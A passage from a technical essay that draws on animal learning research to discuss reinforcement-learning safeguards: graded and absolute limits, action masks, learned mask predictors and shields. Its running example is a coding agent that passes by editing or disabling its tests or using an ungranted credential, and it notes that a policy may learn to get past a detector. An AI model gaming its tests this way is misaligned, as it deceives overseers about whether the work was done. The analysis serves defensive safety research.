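In 1971 Seligman used the same scale to explain human phobias. People fear snakes, spiders and heights far more often than electrical outlets or hammers, though outlets and hammers injure more people today. He proposed that evolution had prepared people to learn quickly to fear dangers their ancestors faced, and to lose those fears slowly.

Arne Öhman and colleagues began testing this in the mid-1970s. They showed volunteers pictures of snakes and spiders, or of flowers and mushrooms, and paired the pictures with electric shocks. After the shocks stopped, bodily signs of fear persisted for the snakes and spiders but soon faded for the flowers and mushrooms. Later researchers didn't consistently reproduce this difference, which had been the main evidence that prepared fears are hard to lose. Richard McNally reviewed the literature in 2016 and called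 the evidence mixed. The more dependable finding may be that people are better at telling which pictures predict shock when the pictures are threatening than when they are harmless.

Graham Davey proposed in 1995 that people already expect snakes to be dangerous, partly because of their culture, and that this expectation, rather than an inherited association, makes the fear easy to learn and maintain. Experiments on monkeys suggest that culture isn't the whole explanation. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka played videos of frightened monkeys to laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that had never encountered a snake. The observers learned to fear toy snakes but not artificial flowers, although the monkeys in the videos showed the same fear of both. Some fears may also develop without any learned association.

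A designer can build a graded limit in two ways. One, corresponding to Davey's account, is to start the policy with a low probability of the unwanted behaviour, as though it expected a bad result. The other, corresponding to Seligman's, is to reduce how much each reward strengthens that behaviour. A low starting probability makes the behaviour rare at first, but once the agent tries it, ordinary updates can strengthen it as fast as any other behaviour. Reducing the effect of each reward still slows this strengthening after the behaviour has appeared.

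### When a built-in bias is worth having

It is easy to invent an evolutionary explanation for a bias after the fact. In a University of Missouri–St. Louis announcement (UMSL, 2014), the biologist Aimee Dunlap dismissed earlier explanations of prepared learning as "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". Dunlap and David Stephens tested the idea by making prepared learning evolve.

Researchers bred fruit flies for dozens of generations in conditions where either odour or colour, depending on the population, reliably warned of an unpleasant taste. Each population became better at learning about the cue that had been reliable for its ancestors than about the other cue. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of inborn abilities in young animals, cites this as support for the view that reliable associations in a species' past shape what it learns easily. Those flies can't be tested further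 because the laboratory lost them during its pandemic shutdown, according to Cognition on the Wing's page *experimental evolution of cognition*.

The research group reasons that if the best action never changes, an animal can be born performing it and needn't learn. Learning is useful when the best action changes, and a readiness to learn from one kind of cue is useful if that cue is a better guide than the others. That readiness becomes a handicap when the cue stops being reliable.

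A small calculation applies this to a designer. Suppose the designer thinks a behaviour is harmful with probability $q$. Suppose also that a harmless behaviour earns a high reward with probability $r$, and a harmful one with probability $1-r$. If the rewards are independent, the odds that the behaviour is harmful after $n$ high rewards in a row are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^n$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0.75$, the odds that the behaviour is harmful start at 9 to 1, then fall to 3 to 1 after one high reward and to even after two. A third high reward makes the behaviour more likely harmless than harmful. A graded limit suits this case because the designer's suspicion should delay learning, but enough evidence should eventually override it.

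With $r = 0.5$, the odds stay at 9 to 1 no matter how many rewards arrive. A loophole has the same effect. The coding agent passes its tests whether it fixed the program or disabled the tests, so another pass is no evidence of which it did. The errors also aren't independent, since the same trick works on the same tests every time. In this case, a graded limit only makes the agent learn the wrong behaviour later.

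### Fear as a trade of efficiency for safety

Animals also have biases about how to act before they have learned what works. They tend to approach things that predict reward and withdraw from things that predict punishment, which psychologists call Pavlovian biases. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* describes how these biases make it hard for people and animals to approach a cue they associate with punishment, even when approaching is the right response.

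Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, studied whether such a bias could be useful. Their simulated learner adds an inborn fear response to ordinary reward learning. In simplified form, its tendency to take action $a$ is

$$(1-\omega)\,Q(a) + \omega\,F(a)$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the learned value of action $a$, counting both rewards and punishments. $F(a)$ is the bias from fear, which favours withdrawal where the learner expects punishment. The weight $\omega$ sets how firm this bias is. At 0 the learner ignores fear, and at 1 fear alone determines the choice.

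In one simulation, the learner crossed a grid to reach a goal worth +1, with painful squares worth −0.1 each. Mahajan and colleagues measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 attempts and efficiency by the number of steps. A fixed weight of 0.5 on the bias led to less pain than a weight of 0.1 but took more steps. A weight of 0.9 was too firm for this environment and did badly on both safety and efficiency, because the learner wandered around avoiding pain without finding the goal and kept hitting painful squares by accident.

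A second simulation offered a reward of 0.1 on one side of a maze and 1 on the other, with at least 0.5 worth of pain on the way to the larger reward. Without the fear bias, the learner chose the two sides about equally often. As the bias grew, the learner missed out on the larger reward and also learned less about the value of the states leading to it. A learner that rarely visits a place can't discover that its fear of that place is excessive.

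Mahajan and colleagues improved on the fixed bias by letting $\omega$ vary. They set it to a running average of how far outcomes differed from the learner's predictions, multiplied by a constant and capped at 1. This made the learner cautious in unfamiliar surroundings and bolder as they became predictable. In the grid, it was almost as safe as with a fixed weight of 0.5 and much more efficient. The value of $\omega$ settled at 0.42 rather than falling to zero because one move in ten went astray at random, so outcomes were never fully predictable.

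They then looked for the same pattern in 28 people, who decided in virtual reality whether to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand away. The wrong choice usually brought a painful shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the 240 trials but did in the second. Direct measures of behaviour showed no statistically significant effect, but a model with a changing fear bias fit the choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed bias. Because uncertainty always fell between the two halves, the experiment didn't test whether caution returns when outcomes become unpredictable again. Mahajan and colleagues also accept that an ordinary learner that weighs punishments more heavily might behave similarly, so the results don't show that a separate fear system is necessary.

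Relaxing the coding agent's limit as outcomes become predictable would be risky. A working hack earns its reward every time, so the agent's predictions would improve as it cheated more, and the limit would relax just as cheating became routine. The relevant uncertainty is whether the proxy reward still agrees with the true objective, and resolving it takes evidence from outside the reward, such as a person inspecting a sample of the programs.

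### Separate teaching signals in the brain

The brain uses more than one kind of signal to teach its circuits. Researchers have long associated dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells release, with reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a second kind of dopamine signal in mice, which reflects how unexpected the animal's own action was, whether or not the action led to a reward.

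The mice heard a burst of tones and went to one port if the tones were mostly low and another if they were mostly high. The researchers recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. In the lower part, the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with rewards and dipped when an expected reward didn't come. In the rear part, the tail, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as the mice learned which action went with which sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar cue. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change this response.

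Experiments that interfered with the signal suggest that it contributes to learning. Mice learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance after researchers destroyed the dopamine cells supplying the tail of the striatum. Triggering dopamine there when a mouse responded to a sound with a particular action biased its later choices towards that action. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no significant effect. Computer models couldn't learn the task from the action signal alone, because it strengthens whatever the animal already does. The animal first has to learn the right action through reward, and repetition then makes the connection between the sound and that action more stable.

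The division is partial. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats in the nucleus accumbens, the main part of the ventral striatum, and in the dorsomedial striatum, an upper, inner part. In both regions, dopamine followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards, so a single region can carry more than one kind of signal.

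These findings give a biological precedent for sending different learning signals to different parts of a learner, as gradient routing does in artificial networks. They don't show that this separation keeps bad behaviour contained. In the mouse, both circuits influence the same choices, and repetition can strengthen a habit that reward started. If an artificial learner also had a signal that strengthened repeated actions, cutting off the reward for a hack would not be enough to stop it from growing stronger.

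### Where the analogy fails

Evolution selected these biases because animals that had them left more offspring, not because they prevented animals from gaming their own rewards, and often they don't prevent it. The rats in the 1966 experiment were well prepared to learn about poison, but they still drank saccharin, which provides no energy. It tastes sweet, and sweetness is a proxy for nourishment.

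Evolution also had a very long time to tune the biases, and animals that inherited bad ones were less likely to survive and reproduce. A designer has only a few training runs and may not be able to tolerate a single serious mistake. The fruit flies needed dozens of generations to adjust to a change in which cue was reliable, whereas a loophole can appear in a coding environment overnight.

A rat's learning bias works through taste, which already separates the relevant cue from the rest of its experience. No ready-made sense distinguishes honest code from a disguised hack, so the designer of a similar bias has to supply a detector, and training may teach the policy to get past it.

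### Choosing between absolute and graded limits

Even without a disguised hack, a graded limit on credit can weaken as the unwanted behaviour spreads. Suppose the coding agent cheats with probability $p$ and otherwise works honestly for a lower reward. The designer multiplies the credit for cheating by $c$, but still compares every attempt with the average of the whole group. On average, the push towards cheating is then this fraction of what it would be without the limit:

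$$c(1-p) + p$$

With $c = 0.1$, the push is about 11% of its normal size when the agent cheats once in a hundred attempts, but 55% when it cheats half the time. Cheating raises the group's average, so honest attempts fall below it and the update makes them less likely. Setting $c$ to 0 doesn't solve this, because the push is still $p$ times its normal size. For the limit to be absolute, the designer must also leave cheating attempts out of the average, as in the earlier screening example.

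An absolute limit makes sense when reward can't distinguish the behaviour from honest work, or when one occurrence could do damage that later success can't repair. For the coding agent, such behaviours include editing the scoring tests and using a credential it wasn't given. The designer is confident that both are wrong for the task, and more training reward would be no reason to reconsider.

A graded limit is better for actions that are usually a bad sign but sometimes necessary, such as replacing a large part of a working program. Forbidding this entirely would prevent some good repairs, and the agent would never produce the evidence that the rule was too strict. The designer could start with reduced credit for large rewrites and restore full credit if the rewritten programs keep passing independent checks.

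## Removing actions from the learner's choices

The most direct absolute limit is an action mask, which removes an action before the agent chooses. Masks are common in game-playing programs, where they prevent illegal moves. A program for the strategy game Dota 2 had a list of 1,837,080 actions, most of them unavailable at any given moment. A designer can also mask an action that is possible but unwanted, such as the coding agent's command for editing tests.

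### How a mask works

In each situation $s$, the policy network gives every action $a$ a score $z_a(s)$, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To mask an action, the program replaces the action's score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the action gets no probability. Softmax then divides by a smaller total, so the permitted actions share the missing probability in proportion to what they already had. The network still calculates the original score, but the program ignores it.

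*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, here labelled A to D, that all have a score of 1. Without a mask, each has a probability of 0.25. Masking C raises the probability of the other three to 0.33 each.

A mask has to leave at least one action available. If the program gives every action the same huge negative score, softmax makes them all equally likely, so the agent can take forbidden actions. The coding agent therefore needs an action that is always permitted, such as stopping to report that it can't continue. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses a different rule in a small simulated world. Each action has an acceptability value between 0 and 1, and the agent may choose only actions with a value of at least 0.5. If there are none, it may choose only those with the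 highest value.

### What a mask does to the update

Suppose the agent chooses A and receives a reward of 1. The policy-gradient update changes each action's score in proportion to the derivative of the logarithm of A's probability with respect to that score. For A's score, the derivative is 1 minus A's probability. For any other action's score, it is the negative of that action's probability.

| | A | B | C | D |
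|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| C masked | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Without a mask, rewarding A lowers C's score. With the mask, C's original score no longer affects any probability, so its gradient is zero and the reward neither strengthens nor weakens C.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the update with masking is still a correct policy gradient. In any situation, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy can be treated as an ordinary policy. The update improves how the policy behaves with the mask on, but it isn't guaranteed to improve how the same network behaves without it.

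A programmer can also have the agent choose actions from the masked probabilities but calculate the update from the unmasked ones, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. Rewarding A then pushes C down by 0.25, but if A turns out badly, with an advantage of −1, the same rule pushes C up by 0.25, although the agent never tried it. Under GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so these pushes on C cancel out across attempts at the same choice. Naive masking therefore does not reliably train the forbidden action away.

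### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a simplified strategy game. The agent earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. To give an order, the agent first had to select a square containing a unit it could command. A random selection had a 12.5% chance of being valid on the smallest map and about a 0.35% chance on the largest.

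One group of agents had a mask on unit selection. Others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table gives the average return over four training runs, using the best penalty for each map. The last column is for agents that trained with the mask and then played without it.

| Map size | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
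| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Most of the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid selections, but on the larger maps they almost never harvested anything. A penalty of 1 led to a return of zero even on the smallest map, apparently because it discouraged agents from exploring.

Naive masking did well on most maps. On the smallest map it scored 59.6, because the agent learned to fetch resources from the far side. But it made the policy change much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for proper masking.

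Masks outperformed penalties most where invalid actions vastly outnumbered valid ones. A coding agent with ten commands, one of them forbidden, is more like the smallest map, where a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask. The game also identified invalid actions without error, so the agents could not disguise one.

### How a penalty can suppress a useful action

For several years, the theory explained why masking was legitimate but not why training without it worked so poorly. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identified one cause. When training makes an action less likely in situations where it is invalid, it also makes the action less likely in situations where the agent will need it.

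Their example is an agent that must walk right along a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending does nothing in the corridor, so training reinforces "right" and makes "descend" less likely there. The network uses the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it.

Let $s^*$ be the situation where the action $a$ is needed, $n$ the number of actions, and $T$ the number of updates before the agent first reaches $s^*$. If all actions start out equally likely, then

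$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \kappa_\tau$$

$K_T$ is the total downward push that reaches $s^*$ from other situations. The contribution of update $\tau$ is

$$\kappa_\tau = \alpha\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_\tau(a \mid s)\, |A_\tau(s,a)|\, \phi(s)\big]$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of features the network uses to represent situation $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over the situations the agent visits. The push is strong if the agent still tries the action often, the action does badly, and the network represents the visited situations similarly to $s^*$. The theorem assumes that the action is worse than some valid alternative in every situation the agent has visited, and that the combined push is positive.

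Zabounidis and colleagues tested this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending when at a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. The bound gives 0.01% when $K_T$ is about 5.4. The probability then stayed under 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between roughly 50% and 100%.

The proof treats the features as fixed, but a real network changes them during training. The bound is also exponential in the total push, not necessarily in training time, because each push shrinks as the agent tries the action less often. The unmasked agents eventually recovered. With the strongest of three networks, the final return was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In an easier version of the game, the unmasked agent finished slightly ahead, at 19.2 against 18.9.

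The same thing could happen to the coding agent. Suppose the designer penalises it for editing tests when it repairs programs, but other tasks require it to write new tests. If the network represents the two kinds of task similarly, the penalty also makes the agent less likely to write tests when someone asks for them. A mask that applies only to repair tasks avoids this.

The theorem doesn't cover an open loophole, because there the forbidden action earns more than the honest alternatives. Shared parameters could then spread the hack to tasks where the agent has never tried it.

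### What remains behind the mask

A mask blocks an action without training the agent's tendency to choose it. In the four-action example, the changes to the permitted scores in each update add up to zero, so the average permitted score stays at 1. If training leaves A with a score of 3 and B and D with 0, C still has its original score of 1. With the mask on, the agent chooses A about 91% of the time and never chooses C. If someone removes the mask, the agent chooses C 11% of the time, and B and D only 4% each.

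The forbidden action now scores higher than two permitted ones, though it has never earned a reward. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) explains that training lowers the scores of permitted actions that turn out badly but doesn't change the scores of masked actions. A coding agent that fails at most of its honest attempts could also come to score a forbidden action above permitted ones.

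The example treats the scores as independent, but in a network, updates to shared parameters can change a masked action's score. If the coding agent earns rewards for editing tests on test-writing tasks, the resulting updates can also raise the same command's score on repair tasks, where the mask hides the increase. Even if the designer masks a command everywhere, its score can drift as training changes the features the network uses to calculate it. The score could move in either direction, so a designer can't assume that a long period of masking has weakened the agent's tendency to use the command.

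Masked training also gives the network little training signal about where an action is allowed. Zabounidis and colleagues found that, after training with a mask, the network's internal features in situations where an action was valid had a correlation of about 0.8 to 1.0 with those in situations where it was invalid.

### When the mask comes off

Huang and Ontañón concluded from their last experiment that agents still behave somewhat usefully after the mask is removed. On the 16 × 16 map, however, those agents selected an invalid unit about 165 times per episode of at most 200 steps. An invalid selection in this game only wastes a step, whereas the actions a safety mask removes have real effects. An agent could therefore keep scoring well after its mask is removed while taking the actions the designer had forbidden.

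In Craftax, the agents' return fell from 45.6 with the mask to −0.9 without it. In a simpler task, where the agent opens doors along a corridor, the return fell from 1.0 to 0.3.

Removing a shield causes similar trouble. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that when agents played a snake game without a shield, the agent trained without one outperformed every agent trained with one, including those that had lost 100 points whenever the shield blocked an action. A possible reason is that the penalty applied to actions that might lead to an accident later, not specifically to those that caused one immediately.

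*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) likewise reports that agents rely too much on a shield. When it is suddenly switched off, they remember some good decisions but still have to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. The researchers also tried phasing the shield out to discourage the agent from relying on it.

Phasing out the mask makes sense when the forbidden action leads to a bad result that the agent can learn from, as when the snake in a game of Snake crashes and loses. But a coding agent that edits its tests gets full reward, so lifting the mask during training would teach it to edit them. When the forbidden action exploits a loophole like this, the mask has to stay on for as long as training continues, and also in deployment unless something else replaces it.

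Balogh also argues for keeping a veto that applies when the agent acts, because it holds no matter how large the agent's own reward for the forbidden action becomes. A fixed penalty works only if that reward has an upper limit and the penalty is large enough. For example, a penalty of 10 stops deterring test edits once an edit is worth over 10 points more than the best honest action. Balogh's guarantee depends on the veto itself being protected, and he has no general result on whether an agent that could remove the veto would keep it.

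### Replacing the mask with a learned predictor

Sometimes the true mask isn't available in deployment. For example, information about which of a robot's actions are possible or safe may be available in a simulator but not on the physical robot. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the mask. They add one small output per action that estimates whether the action is valid in the current situation, and train these outputs on the true masks. Mistakes count more in this training if they would change the policy's behaviour more. In deployment, the program masks every action whose estimated chance of being valid is 50% or less.

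The table shows average returns in Craftax for the three networks.

| Network | Trained without a mask | Trained with a mask, then unmasked | With predictor, true mask | With predictor, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 26.9 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The hybrid network's return fell by about 11%, from 48.8 with the true mask to 43.2 when the predictor replaced it. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the return of a network trained without a mask. The predictor still prevented the collapse.

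These returns measure how well the agent plays, not how often a forbidden action gets through. The predictors were about 99% accurate, which is less reassuring for safety than for a game. If a predictor wrongly permitted a forbidden action in 1% of decisions, and the errors were independent, 63% of 100-step episodes would contain at least one such error. The policy has never learned to avoid forbidden actions, so it may well take one that the predictor permits.

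*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) also looked for control that lasts beyond training, but masked part of the reward instead of an action. Its agents played Coup, a card game in which players can lie about their cards. They learned separate estimates of how much each action would contribute to winning, to successful lies and to two other goals. Setting the weight on lying to zero or below after training made the agents more honest without compromising their ability to win. The agents could still lie, though, and the estimate for winning would still favour a lie that helped them win.

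### Finding out which actions to mask

A designer can often write a mask by hand or compute it from a model of what is safe, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. A language model can also receive its mask as text in the prompt, as in *VAM* (2026). The model in *VAM* can still choose a forbidden action, but doing so brings a penalty and ends the attempt.

In some applications, working out the mask is the hardest part of the computation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of designing a building, where checking whether one change is permitted may take extensive simulation. They study a learner that discovers the mask by trying actions. Whether an action is permitted depends on a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with unknown weights. Trying an action reveals its exact sum, and trying a forbidden one ends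 the episode.

A learner that never repeats a mistake it could have foreseen makes at most $d$ mistakes, because each one settles one unknown. If an episode has $H$ steps worth at most 1 point each, learning the mask costs at most $dH$ points. Reboul and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case and with enough episodes, every learner loses at least

$$\frac{H}{4}(d-1)$$

With 16 features and 10 steps, the total loss in that worst case is between 37.5 and 160 points. The learner's situation is like having to guess which one of many doors is permitted.

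The learner can often risk less reward by choosing when to test an action. If it can get the same information on the last step of an episode, it can collect most of the reward first and risk only the final point. Reboul and colleagues designed an algorithm that plans for such opportunities and compared it with one that always acts as though untested actions were permitted. When both started with knowledge of a similar mask from an earlier task, the planning algorithm lost less reward in all but the smallest problems.

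This approach makes mistakes less harmful to the learner, but the learner still has to make them. Those mistakes are acceptable in a sandbox that the designer can reset, but not when a coding agent might use somebody's credential on a live system. The method also needs accurate feedback after every attempt. When the coding agent edits its tests, the environment reports a pass, so the designer would need a separate check to label the edit as forbidden.

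A learner can learn more from each mistake if its designer can state some rules in advance. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) gave their learner the conditions under which each action is allowed, but did not describe the current situation in those terms. In a Sudoku task, for example, the rules forbid repeating a number in a row or column, and the learner has to work out from the raw input which numbers are already there. Its only feedback on this is whether a move broke a rule.

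With Han and colleagues' method, 4.3% of training episodes in the largest version of the ordinary Sudoku task contained a violation, compared with 100% for both a standard method and one that penalised violations. Across all 16 tasks, their method's rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%, with more violations early in training, before the learner could interpret the situation reliably. In a separate test, they trained both their method and the penalty-based one on a single violation. The penalty-based method made only that action less likely, while theirs ruled out four related actions.

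Some learned masks are built for efficiency rather than safety. The mask in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) speeds up exploration by removing actions that hardly change what happens next or that duplicate other actions. Such a mask would probably still let the learner edit a test file, because that edit has a large and distinctive effect.

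### When the mask is wrong

Some masks enforce a rule of thumb about good decisions, and *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can help a great deal. One agent in the paper had to keep a company's electricity use below a threshold by switching off the air conditioning, which it could do only three times a day. It found out only at the end of the day whether it had succeeded. Without a mask, it never succeeded. With a mask that let it switch off the air conditioning only when forecast demand was high, it succeeded every time with perfect forecasts and 34% of the time with the noisiest ones.

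In a second problem, the agent ordered stock for a warehouse, and the masks kept its orders close to or above the amount a standard formula recommended. When delivery times varied at random and running out of stock was expensive, the better mask cut the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93. When running out was cheap, the formula was a poor guide, and the same mask raised the average cost from 3.27 to 3.56.

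Stappert and colleagues could see this loss because they also trained an agent without a mask and compared the costs, which were what the company cared about. The designer of the coding agent can't rely on the same comparison. An unmasked agent may get a higher proxy reward just by learning to edit its tests, so a gap in reward wouldn't show that the mask had blocked useful work.

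## Blocking unsafe actions before they take effect

Whoever writes an action mask has to know which actions to forbid in each situation. That is easy when the harm is immediate, as when the coding agent overwrites a test file. But some actions do no harm themselves and still lead to situations where harm is unavoidable. A shield searches a model of the environment for such situations and blocks the actions that could lead to them.

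### How a shield is built

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains shielding with the example of a drone that delivers packages among buildings while the wind pushes it off course. The designer starts with a safety rule, such as "the drone never crashes into a building". Any violation of a safety rule must happen at a definite moment. "The drone eventually arrives" isn't a safety rule, because a drone that is still flying could still arrive later. A shield can help with that kind of goal only indirectly, for example by keeping the drone from draining its battery on the way.

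The second component is a simplified model of the environment. It divides the map into cells and leaves out details that don't affect whether the drone crashes, such as the temperature and the package's destination. In the part of the map the review works through, the drone can fly north or east, and in either case the wind can push it northeast instead. Cells 5A and 5B (column 5, rows A and B) contain buildings.

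The designer then turns the model into a game in which the drone chooses a move and the wind, treated as an opponent, determines which of the possible outcomes follows. The model might include the probability of each gust, but an absolute guarantee has to hold even if the wind always produces the worst possible outcome.

The last step works backwards from the crashes. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state in which each of the agent's actions has some outcome inside the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states and $D_k$ is the set after $k$ rounds, then

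$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ has an outcome in } D_k \,\}$$

The first round adds cell 4A, because the wind can carry the drone from there into 5B whether it flies north or east. If 4B is dangerous too, the next round adds 3A, since flying north from 3A can end in 4B and flying east can end in 4A or 4B. A drone in 3A is two moves away from any building, yet the wind can already force a crash. The total computation time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

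The finished shield allows an action only if all its outcomes lie outside the final set. Every state outside that set has at least one such action, or the computation would have added the state to the set. A drone that starts in a safe cell therefore always has a safe move. The shield also blocks no more than necessary, because the wind could force a crash after any blocked action.

A shield can block an action several seconds before it would cause a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield refuses to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three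 seconds at full inflow add 6 litres, which would take the tank from 93 to a permitted 99 but from 94 to a forbidden 100. The computation derived this limit, which was not written into the rule, from a game with 602 states.

### Listing safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The list is an action mask calculated from a model, so the earlier points about the gradient of a masked policy apply. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice.

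A pre-shield lets the agent choose among the safe actions, but the learning algorithm has to accept a mask. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns, but someone has to decide what replaces an unsafe action. A fixed action such as braking is simple but may interfere with the task. Alshiekh and colleagues instead had the agent rank its preferred actions, and the shield took the first safe one.

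For the coding agent, a pre-shield would remove a command from the agent's options, while a post-shield would intercept the command and perhaps return an error message. Commands are free text and can be written in many ways, so intercepting them is usually more practical than listing every safe command in advance.

### The first experiments

Engineers had used shields on other kinds of software before Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning. Alshiekh's team tested shields on robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Computing a shield took two seconds or less for the grid worlds, the car and the tank.

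The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but they found it much sooner with one. In *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing needlessly without any rescued divers. The score stayed about the same. The agent learned from raw screen images, but the shield read its inputs directly from the game's simulator, which usually isn't possible outside a game.

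These were small problems with accurate models, and later demonstrations have used similar ones. In a 2026 test from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent crossed slippery ground beside lava and lost a point each time it slid in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. A designer who looked only at its reward could have missed the slides.

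### When some risk is unavoidable

An absolute guarantee can be too much to ask. If a sensor has a tiny chance of failing at any moment, a shield that assumes the worst may find no safe action at all. A probabilistic shield therefore keeps the probabilities in the model and allows actions whose risk is below a limit. The risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

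Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability any policy could achieve of eventually reaching an unsafe state from $s'$. The formula therefore measures how dangerous one action is if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

Könighofer and colleagues tested shields with risk limits of 0, 3% and 5% and a 20-step lookahead on a drone in gusty wind. With a limit of 0, the drone flew all the way around the buildings and earned a lower final reward. The two looser shields let it fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. They led to faster learning and higher reward than either no shield or a limit of 0, but more accidents than a limit of 0.

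The assumption about safe behaviour afterwards has a serious flaw, which the review illustrates with a chain of four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is always safe, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The designer wants the total probability of failure to be at most 10%. At the first step, B has a risk of exactly 0.1, because the agent could take A from then on. The shield allows it. If the agent survives, the same calculation at the second step again gives 0.1, and so on. An agent that takes B all four times fails with probability

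$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

Every decision passed the check, but the total is more than three times the limit.

A stricter limit at each step doesn't solve this. To keep four equal risks below 10% in total, each would have to be below about 2.6%. The shield would then never allow B, although taking it once is within the 10% limit. The shield could instead record whether the agent has already taken B. Könighofer and colleagues note that shields of this kind tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they use the version that checks each step separately.

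### Keeping an account of the risk

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, take up the problem of memory. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment in which actions have uncertain outcomes.) One of their shields keeps a running total. At each step it adds the extra risk of the agent's choice over the safest choice, multiplied by the probability of having got that far. In the chain, four choices of B would contribute

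$$0.1 + 0.9(0.1) + 0.9^2(0.1) + 0.9^3(0.1) \approx 0.34$$

The first B uses up the whole 10%. A second would bring the total to 19%, so the shield blocks it.

This running total works for the chain because there is only one way through it, but it can fail when the environment branches. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right, and on each side it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to fail. The limit on the risk of failure is 50%, so an agent may be reckless on one side but not both. But the shield counts only the risk on the side where the agent ends up, which is 50% whichever side that is. It therefore allows both reckless actions, and the total risk is 100%.

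Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. If the shield allows the reckless action on both sides, it lets an unsafe policy through. If it blocks the action on one side, it interferes with a policy that is reckless only on that side and is therefore safe overall.

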